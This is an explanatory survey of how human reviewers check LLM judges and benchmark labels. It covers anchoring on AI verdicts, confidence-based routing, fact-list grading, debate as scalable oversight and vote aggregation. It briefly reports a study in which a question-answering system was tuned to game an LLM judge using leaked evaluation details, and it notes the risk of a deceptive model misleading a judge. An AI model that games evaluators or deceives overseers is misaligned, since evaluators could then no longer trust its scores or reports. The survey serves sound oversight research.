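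If evaluators now score the machine against the reviewed labels, it appears to be 96.1% accurate, when it is really right 90% of the time. Another reviewer might label the same outputs without seeing the machine's answers and also make 79 errors. If there are only two possible labels and this reviewer's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the two will agree on about 84% of outputs:

(0.900 × 0.921) + (0.100 × 0.079) ≈ 0.837

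Both sets of reference labels are 92.1% accurate, yet one overstates the machine's performance by about six points and the other understates it by about six. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the number of wrong labels alone whether the score is too high or too low. They also need to know whether the reviewer makes the same errors as the machine.

Dietz and colleagues based their planted-error test on vigilance tests in security work. Evaluators would flip some of the machine's labels at random or construct misleading ones, and reward annotators for finding the errors. If the reviewer in the example treated planted errors like the machine's own, the reviewer would catch only about 30% of them, a problem that can't be seen from the 96.1% agreement alone.

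The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If they catch 30 out of 100, it narrows to between 21% and 40%.

A randomly flipped label is often an obvious error, such as "unfaithful" on a plainly faithful summary, while a judge's real mistake may involve only one misattributed date. Reviewers will probably catch more of the flips than of the real mistakes, so their score on the test will overstate f. Evaluators could get a closer estimate by planting errors the judge actually made on items whose correct labels they already know. They also have to remove all the planted labels afterwards, or the ones reviewers missed will end up in the benchmark.

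The test does not measure b, the share of correct labels that a reviewer changes to incorrect ones. Rewarding reviewers for every error they report could increase b, since a reviewer who objects to everything will find all the planted errors. A sensible scheme would also penalise objections to labels known to be correct.

### Two benchmarks whose reviewers judged first

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Reviewers for two recent benchmarks did this, then looked at the machine's answer and responded to it.

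*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot harmless-looking details that together give away something private. For example, a traveller's requests for a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and the grams of carbohydrate in each meal together reveal that the traveller has diabetes. Language models wrote the test messages, and a panel of models checked their quality. Four of the benchmark's authors then audited 400 messages that the panel had accepted, with two reviewers for each. The reviewers first judged every message without seeing the panel's verdicts, then saw its decisions and reasons and could change their minds.

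The reviewers' final judgements matched the panel's majority on 14,505 of 15,314 decisions. In 802 of the remaining 809, the reviewer failed something the panel had passed. The benchmark's creators conclude that the reviewers did not defer to the panel.

That conclusion is too strong for these figures. All 400 messages had already passed the panel's check, so the panel had given relatively few failing verdicts for reviewers to overturn, and nearly all disagreements were bound to be cases where a reviewer failed something the panel had passed. The 809 cases also exclude any objection that a reviewer dropped after seeing the panel's verdict. The reviewers explicitly adopted 14,451 of the panel's majority votes, and their final judgements differed from only 348 of these.

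Other results from the audit are better evidence of the reviewers' independence. One reviewer passed 109 of 200 messages on all the essential criteria and another passed 192. Paired reviewers reached the same overall verdict on only 70% of messages. Four people copying the same panel would have differed much less. So the reviewers probably did not copy the panel wholesale, but they may still have deferred to it on many individual points. Comparing their first judgements with their final ones would show how often they did.

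*QuasiLeak-Bench* made such a comparison in a second study, though for a different task. The same number of reviewers searched 200 other messages for revealing groups of details and submitted their answers. They then saw the groups Claude Opus 5 had proposed and could revise their own answers. On a strict variant of F1, scaled from 0 to 100, the reviewers scored 23.0 alone and 53.7 after revising, while Claude alone scored 60.1.

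Claude had found 94 of the 126 groups in the messages. The reviewers' revised answers kept 80 of these but included only two of the 32 that Claude had missed, even though the reviewers had just searched each message themselves. They were reasonably good at filtering the proposals, keeping 82% of the proposed phrases that were real clues and only 57% of those that were irrelevant.

The reviewers' losses may be less serious than they appear. Language models built the answer key and an earlier Claude model checked it, so the scores may favour Claude's judgement of which details reveal a secret. In the audit, both reviewers accepted that a group of details revealed the stated fact for only 77% of groups, so some of the 14 groups that reviewers lost may have been debatable.

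Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about what a second review can prove. For *DyMT-ESB*, a test of social bias in long conversations, three of them independently labelled 125 model replies as biased or unbiased. Their majority label matched an LLM judge's label for 79% of the replies (Cohen's kappa 0.31). Each annotator then read the judge's label and reasons for the replies on which they had disagreed with it, and decided whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97% and kappa to 0.91.

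Hida and colleagues say that the second set of figures should not count as a measure of independent agreement, and they base their main results on the first. They are right, partly because of anchoring and partly because the annotators revisited only their disagreements with the judge, so their agreement with it could rise but not fall. Even accepting labels at random would have raised it. The annotators also had to decide only whether a label was acceptable, which is a lower standard than whether it was the best one. Similar caution applies to the hallucination-detection study, whose adjudicators could read both models' reasons while relabelling the data.

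### What judging first fixes and what it leaves

When reviewers label an item before seeing the machine's verdict on it, that verdict cannot influence their initial label. Evaluators can use these initial labels to measure how often reviewers and the machine agree, and to see which labels reviewers change after seeing the verdict. With an independent answer key for a sample of items, evaluators can also check whether those changes corrected errors or introduced them.

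These benefits depend on keeping the reviewer's first label. If the annotation software overwrites it when the reviewer revises it, only the influenced label remains. If Hida and colleagues had kept only their second set of figures, the judge would have seemed to agree with people almost perfectly.

The label a reviewer gives before seeing the judge's verdict is also the right one for scoring that judge. The revised label may be more accurate, because a second opinion can alert the reviewer to a mistake, and evaluators may prefer it for other purposes. But it can still favour models that resemble the judge. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with unassisted people, so labels influenced by GPT-4 may raise Llama's score too.

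Showing reviewers the machine's answer after each item can still influence how they label later ones. Schroeder and colleagues propose that a machine's suggestions may teach new annotators how to do a complex task. A reviewer who has seen 50 of a judge's verdicts may start applying the judge's standards to the 51st item before seeing its verdict. Evaluators can prevent this by collecting all the reviewers' first labels before revealing any of the machine's answers.

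The usual objection to having people label everything from scratch is that it costs too much. That objection is weaker for tasks like the one Schroeder and colleagues studied, where people working alone were no slower than people checking suggestions. Where labelling from scratch takes much longer, evaluators can have reviewers judge a random sample before seeing the suggestions, and use those judgements to estimate how far the suggestions have shifted labels on the rest.

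Having reviewers judge first doesn't give them knowledge or attention they lack. Working alone, the four *QuasiLeak-Bench* reviewers missed most of the revealing details, although all were researchers in language technology and privacy. Their first answers were independent of Claude's but too incomplete to make a good answer key.

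## Which information helps reviewers judge correctly

A machine could give reviewers better access to evidence without revealing its verdict, for example by searching the web and quoting what it finds. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which kinds of help from a machine make people better at checking a language model's claims.

### The fact-checking task

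The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people whether each sentence was accurate. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, then adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater sees the whole answer but judges only that sentence.

Raters could also call a sentence unsupported or disputed, and the researchers counted both answers as "inaccurate". If raters said they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, that counted as a wrong answer and lowered the human scores. The researchers recruited the raters from Prolific without selecting them for fact-checking skill. Three other people with fact-checking training judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

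The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained further for this job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 22 of the 33 remaining runs gave "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.67. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5.

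### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority labels 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI 87.7%. On these figures, replacing the AI with people would have made the labels less accurate.

Jain and colleagues instead divided the work by confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority label otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, to people, and accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The gain follows directly:

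gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on that share)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. People who are worse than the machine overall can therefore still improve the labels, provided the machine's confidence score identifies the cases where they are better. If the score had been uninformative, the 280 sentences would have resembled the rest, and sending them to people would have made the labels worse by about a point.

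The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on that particular threshold.

A bigger weakness of this rule is that nobody checks the AI's confident errors. Based on the published percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people saw. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), another study of accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest, also found confident errors, including on pairs of answers whose style was meant to mislead. It advises against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone. Evaluators who use confidence-based routing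 should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts too.

### Quotations helped more than verdicts

The 280 doubtful sentences are an awkward place to offer AI help, because the AI is worse at them than the people it would be helping. In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether its work could still be useful. They divided raters into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each:

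- one group worked without help;
- eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence;
- one saw a debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't.

Showing raters the search results together with the selected quotations was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Individual raters who saw both were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the group without help.

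To see why, the researchers separated the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong. They measured under-reliance by how often raters were still wrong when the AI was right, and over-reliance by how far their accuracy fell below the unaided group's when the AI was wrong.

| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
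| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right but far worse than the unaided group when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right but did no worse than the unaided group when it was wrong.

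Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without its reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance. People seem to follow a verdict more readily when it comes with something that makes it look justified. The over-reliance occurred despite a warning in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes and a reminder on the screen that its output could be misleading.

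Paying for accuracy didn't prevent this either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made unaided people somewhat more accurate on sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on them than unaided people with the same bonus. A persuasive explanation can evidently mislead reviewers even when they want to be right.

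Quotations may work better because the rater has to decide what they show. If the AI finds a passage saying that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and then misreads it, a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. This also makes over-reliance harder to measure. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified the AI's help by whether its final verdict was right, although the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been good. So the 64.0% doesn't show that people can resist misleading quotations.

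Raw search results alone did not significantly change accuracy (68.7%), although raters spent longer on each sentence with them than with any other kind of help. The machine's help seems to be useful because it selects the relevant passages. Every form of help slowed raters down, so the argument for providing it depends on improved accuracy.

The evidence for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with one unaided group, and the result for quotations had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had worked, chance could have produced at least one result that strong up to about 19% of the time. Quotations did significantly better than the debate and a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six kinds of help. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, which, if correct, would cut the improvement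 from six points to four. The evidence that reasoning and verdicts cause over-reliance is stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict would outperform people who saw only quotations when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would outperform individual raters with either kind of help. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that, across the whole set, assisted people did better than unaided people but never better than the AI. A team that tests a review screen on all its items may therefore choose the wrong design for the difficult items that reviewers will receive.

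### Practice reduced the benefit

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers ran the quotation condition again with 264 people, some of whom had taken part before. Their majority labels were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these labels with the AI's confident verdicts raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% from unaided people.

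Practice may explain part of that increase, because the 89.3% came from the first wave, before most raters had much experience of the task. A third wave drew on the same pool of raters after they had improved. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. When the doubtful sentences went to a majority vote of unaided raters, accuracy was 90.3%, and when raters also had search results and quotations, it was 90.5%. Practised raters therefore achieved about half of the earlier two-point improvement without help, although the votes in this wave combined fewer ratings.

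The most leading form of help, which showed the AI's entire output including its verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy. On the 280 sentences, individual raters who saw it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. A likely reason is that the AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so as people's own judgment improved, moving towards the AI's verdict lowered their accuracy more.

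Jain and colleagues call the best combination of human and AI work a moving target. A review screen that helps new annotators may therefore hold them back a few months later. A benchmark team can check for this by occasionally giving a random group of reviewers no help and comparing both groups' judgments with trusted labels.

### How far the findings reach

"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with the majority of three trained people. The researchers checked some of these reference labels by hand and found them very accurate, but didn't publish an error rate. Even a few errors could matter, because the 1.6-point gain from sending doubtful sentences to unaided people amounts to about 30 sentences out of 1,918, all among the cases hardest for the AI. If the trained raters and the crowdworkers sometimes made the same mistake on those sentences, perhaps by trusting the same popular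 but wrong web page, the crowdworkers' answer would be scored as correct and the AI's as wrong.

That problem doesn't justify dismissing the results. The reference labels came from a separate, trained group, and the AI beat the crowdworkers by a wide margin overall when judged against them, so the labels don't simply favour whatever an untrained person would say. Because every group was scored against the same labels, the results are better evidence about how the different kinds of help compare than about exactly how much humans contribute.

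The AI, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also old. Much stronger models are available by late 2026, and people may no longer beat them on the sentences the models are least confident about. If people don't, the formula gives a negative gain and the routing rule does harm. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzed earlier studies in which simple review methods seemed to work, and found that the people in them probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage also shrinks as models improve.

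All the items were single sentences that a search engine could help reviewers judge. Jain and colleagues chose sentences because good reference labels were harder to collect for whole answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) still describe it as an open question whether combined human and AI judgements can beat either alone on realistic tasks.

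Access to search does not always make people more critical either. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. People who start with an answer may look for evidence that supports it and find some. Reviewers may therefore do better with a search for evidence on both sides, like the DeepMind fact-checker's, than with a search box and a proposed answer.

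### Naming the facts instead of scoring the answer

Most evaluation labels describe something longer than a sentence. Dietz and colleagues use the term "black-box labelling" for giving a complex answer a single score, such as 3 out of 5. The score is hard to produce. It is also hard to interpret, because a 3 could mean that the answer left out an important fact, included a false one or was badly organised. If a second expert gives the same answer a 4, an arbiter can't tell what the two experts disagree about.

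In Dietz's nugget method, experts list the facts an answer should contain, and a model looks for them in the answer. This replaces the single score with many small decisions, so two people who disagree can discuss a particular fact and whether it belongs on the list or whether the answer states it.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar division of labour at TREC, a series of shared tests run by the US standards agency NIST. In the 2024 test, systems searched a large collection of web pages and wrote answers to questions from Bing's search logs. The study compared human and machine grading of 45 sets of answers to 56 questions.

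One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The list of facts for it included "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are useful but not essential. The grader, either a NIST assessor or the model GPT-4o, then marked each fact as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The main score counts only full support for vital facts:

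score = vital facts fully supported / all vital facts

GPT-4o checked one answer against four vital facts. It labeled two as fully supported by the answer: that African rulers sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade. It labeled a third, that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, as partly supported, and the fourth, that they waged wars to capture more slaves, as not supported. The answer scores 2/4, or 0.5, on those facts.

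For 36 of the questions, GPT-4o drafted the facts, assessors edited them, and the same assessors matched them to the answers. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of systems with those from more automated processes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they reverse, and −1 when they reverse every pair. A fully automatic process produced a very similar overall ranking (0.887), but the average tau on individual questions was only 0.490. That average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o did only the matching, using the list that people had edited. If we ignore ties, the average share of pairs in the same order rose from about 75% to 83%.

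This is good evidence that a model can take over much of the matching, which would otherwise use a large part of the human budget. It is weaker evidence that people improve the list. In the version with the higher tau, the human and machine graders worked from the same list, so they were bound to agree more than when they used different lists. If the editors had left out an essential fact, both graders would have ignored it and their agreement would not have fallen.

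Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a machine's draft, compared with 2.5 hours to write a list from scratch. Pradeep and colleagues take this as a sign that the assessors weren't simply approving the drafts. That is plausible, but time is poor evidence of independence. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also took longer when they saw suggestions, and those suggestions strongly influenced them. The fully automatic ranking matched the ranking from handwritten lists less closely, at 0.727. Part of that difference comes from having only 20 questions with handwritten lists, but Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have anchored the editors.

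GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. Using the same edited lists, assessors judged 35.6% of facts fully supported and GPT-4o judged 27.2%, mainly because it chose "partly supported" much more often. The rankings of systems can stay the same if GPT-4o is equally strict with all of them, but its scores aren't directly comparable with human scores. Only one person matched each list, so we don't know whether GPT-4o disagreed with the assessors more than another assessor would have.

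The TREC score measures only whether facts are present, so an answer that contains every vital fact and an invented one gets full marks. Dietz's version addresses this with a category of statements to avoid, but experts must anticipate the false statement or notice it in an answer they read.

Fact lists also need to stay secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a question-answering system to write for an LLM judge. The system achieved nearly perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the required facts or the prompt templates, leaked or were predictable. If a model writes the fact list, a system built on a similar model could probably guess much of it, which is a reason for people to write the list themselves.

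While experts are wording a fact, Dietz's prototype also shows them which answers would match and quotes the relevant passages. If the wording is so narrow that it misses answers that clearly state the fact, or so broad that every answer matches, they can change it before grading begins. This seems a sensible way to catch the kind of misreading that the participant with the "#Nike" criterion could not correct.

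After the grading, the prototype shows experts the ranking of systems and lets them change the weights. This is riskier because experts who expected a particular system to win could keep adjusting the weights until it did, and the evaluation would then reproduce their first impression. Hiding the systems' names at this stage too would reduce the risk, as would choosing the weights on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

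The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* describes human oversight of the list as an unsolved problem and matching as easier. The method makes disagreements easier to trace, but none of these studies tested whether fact-based grades or single overall scores agree more closely with an independent standard of answer quality.

### Debate and disagreement resolution

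Fact lists work poorly when the hard part is judging an argument, as when two capable models reach different answers to a physics problem. A reviewer who can't solve the problem might still be able to judge a discussion between the models. Using such discussions is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In the best-known version, debate, each model defends its own answer and tries to expose flaws in the other's.

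*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared debate with a more cooperative method called disagreement resolution. In this method, two models look for the crux, the premise or step on which their answers diverge. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a judge then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

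The test used 620 sets of answers to expert-level multiple-choice questions. In each set, two models had initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were also language models, the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, so the results don't show that human reviewers would benefit from reading the discussions.

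| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each model's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model of each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did badly. One of the two models was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and benchmark. Its average lead was 4.3 points with the first pair and 21.3 points with the second.

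The judge contributed very little to this success. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues' analysis explains why its ability hardly mattered. In simplified form:

judge's accuracy ≈ A + D × q

A is the share of questions on which both models end up agreeing on the right answer, D is the share on which they still disagree, and q is how often the judge picks correctly between them. When D is only a few per cent, even a perfect judge can add only a few percentage points.

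A human who behaved like this judge would be rubber-stamping. Jiang and colleagues call the danger an agreement trap, in which the model with the right answer gives it up and both models settle on the wrong one. The judge then sees two capable models in agreement and a record of how they resolved their differences, and so has less reason to look for an error than before the discussion. The first pair of models often fell into this trap on the hardest benchmark, a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges scored about 38% there after disagreement resolution and about 57% after reading the two models' separate arguments.

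When the researchers tried stronger judges with the first pair, debate scored about three points higher. A judge who can follow the arguments does worse when the models settle the matter first. The same might be true of expert human reviewers, although three model judges are weak evidence for that. The study also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues accept that neither method protects the judge if one model is deceptive.

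The DeepMind experiments tested debate with human judges, who were right on 64.9% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing the debate didn't lead them to make more errors when the AI was wrong, or help them when it was right. The two debate statements together were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored them. The experiment was also a weak test of debate, because each side made only one statement and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

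*Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* notes that most research on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this is cheaper and faster. Model judges are useful for ruling out methods that fail even under favourable conditions. But they don't get bored by long transcripts, and they may not be swayed by confident explanations as the DeepMind raters were. To find out whether a cooperative discussion helps a human arbiter, researchers would have to give people the discussions that ended in agreement traps and count how many of the wrong answers those people accept.

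## Combining independent judgements by vote or statistical model

In the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, combining several people's ratings of each sentence made the labels more accurate. People who judge separately often make different mistakes, so the raters who are right can outvote the one who is wrong. The gain shrinks when raters tend to be wrong about the same items.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

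Suppose three annotators each label an output Pass or Fail. Each is wrong with probability e, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority label is wrong if exactly two annotators are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

majority's error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If e is 0.25, this comes to 0.1875 − 0.03125 = 0.15625, so the majority is wrong about 15.6% of the time, compared with 25% for one annotator. With five such annotators the error rate falls to about 10%, and with nine to about 5%.

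Majority voting increases the error rate when annotators are usually wrong. If e is 0.6, the same formula gives a majority of three an error rate of 64.8%, and adding more annotators raises it further.

A majority vote also gives equal weight to passing a bad output and failing a good one, which may not suit a safety test. Evaluators who mainly fear missing a dangerous output could fail any output that at least one of the three annotators fails. With e at 0.25, they would miss only 1.6% of bad outputs (0.25³) but wrongly fail about 58% of good ones (1 − 0.75³).

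### Why real votes gain less

If five independent raters were each right 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. In the DeepMind data, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority labels based on an average of 5.5 ratings were right 80.6% of the time. Voting helped, but much less than it would have if the raters' errors had been independent.

The comparison is approximate because the number of ratings varied between sentences, some raters were better than others, and Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate".

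Hard items can produce a gap of this size even if raters don't influence each other. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the sentences and 55% of the time on the other half, which still averages 75%. A majority of five is right 99.9% of the time on the easy half but only 59% of the time on the hard half, or about 80% overall. The overall gain is small because most of the errors are on the hard half, where voting removes few of them.

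Mistakes that raters share, such as trusting the same wrong web page, reduce the accuracy of a majority vote more than mistakes they make separately. If only 30% of raters judge a sentence correctly, a majority of five is right just 16% of the time.

The average accuracy of individuals doesn't determine how much a vote will add. When raters saw quotations for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, individuals were again right 75.1% of the time, but their majority labels were right 84.5%. The sentences were different and some raters had more practice, so this doesn't show that quotations made people's errors more independent.

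### How many independent votes a panel contains

Statisticians use a formula from survey sampling to express what a panel loses when its members' errors overlap:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel is worth n independent votes if r is 0, but only one if r is 1, because the judges then always err on the same items.

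In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer served as the reference label. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

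The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where the same models made their usual kinds of errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

Kohli attributes only about 7% of the shortfall to hard items, which seems to conflict with the example above. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that people find easy and models find hard would count as a shared mistake. Kohli also sorted the items into just three levels of difficulty, and sorting them into ten raised the share attributed to hard items to 13.5%. In practice, hard items and shared mistakes are difficult to separate, because an item that most judges misread in the same way is also a hard item.

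Ten people's labels on the same tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do. But this estimate favours people, because the reference label was the majority view of the same hundred annotators, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct.

Better judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

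However, a panel with more independent votes can be less accurate. A panel of 11 judges that included five weaker models was worth 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

Overlapping errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes but cover only 100 pairs. When Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples from one category of a benchmark, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test based on pairs did not. For mathematics questions, this happened in at most 2% of samples. Evaluators who collect five human ratings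 per answer should likewise calculate uncertainty from the number of answers, not the number of ratings.

### Adding people to a machine's vote

People are useful in a mixed panel if they make different mistakes from the models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and models on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The human label was the most common answer among three crowdworkers. These labels were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

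The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. In practice nobody knows this, and the rules the researchers tested for choosing between human and machine answers did no better on average than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

Showing people the machine's answers seems to remove much of this advantage. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%), but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, although anchoring would produce such a drop. If three raters see the same wrong suggestion, they may all repeat it, and their majority label would then look well supported.

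### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Evaluators could weight the votes if they knew each person's error rates, but measuring those rates normally requires the correct labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates and the correct labels together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they developed it to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

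The method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates:

1. Take the majority label of each output as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate how often each annotator says Pass or Fail when the true label is Pass, and how often when it is Fail. This table is the annotator's confusion matrix. Also estimate what share of all outputs are true passes and true fails.
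3. Use those rates to calculate the probability of each true label for every output.
4. Re-estimate the rates from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the share of outputs that have a given true label by the probability of each annotator's vote if that label is correct. Suppose 20% of outputs are true fails. Annotator A catches 90% of them, while B and C are lenient and catch only 40% each. All three wrongly fail 5% of good outputs. On one output, A votes Fail and the other two vote Pass:

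- if the output is a true fail: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.0648
- if the output is a true pass: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361

The probability of a true fail is 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0361), or about 64%, so the model's result is Fail despite the two-to-one majority for Pass. B and C pass most outputs, good or bad, so their Pass votes are weak evidence. A Fail from either of them would be much stronger evidence. In step 4, this output counts as 0.64 of a failure that A caught and 0.36 of a good output that A wrongly failed.

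Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators' votes are independent given the true label. Suppose B and C always vote alike because they misread the rubric in the same way. C's vote then adds no information to B's, and counting their shared vote once would raise the probability of a true fail to 74%.

More seriously, shared errors can corrupt the estimated error rates. Because the method has no answer key, it scores annotators by how well they agree with one another, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If B and C miss the same failures, the majority labels in step 1 record those outputs as passes. A's correct fail labels then look like errors, so the method gives A less influence.

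Kohli's panel shows that this concern is realistic. Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of the items described above, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another reasoning task it did slightly better than the majority, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Evaluators can reduce the risk by including some outputs whose correct labels they already know, so that the estimated error rates don't depend only on which answers are popular.

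The model also needs a lot of data. With two labels, it estimates two error rates per annotator, and with a five-point scale it estimates 20. Thirty ratings from one annotator are too few to estimate all 20 reliably.

Finally, the basic model assumes that an annotator is equally likely to recognise every true fail, whether the flaw is glaring or subtle. An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adds a number for each item:

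probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly labelling an item with an easiness of 1, but only a 55% chance if the item's easiness is 0.1. Disagreement about a subtle flaw therefore does less to lower a good annotator's estimated ability.

### Keeping the uncertainty in the score

Dawid-Skene is usually used to pick one label per output. In the example, it would record a Fail and discard the 36% chance that the output deserved to pass. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, keep that chance in the system's score. They estimate the probabilities in much the same way, then give each output a credit:

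credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

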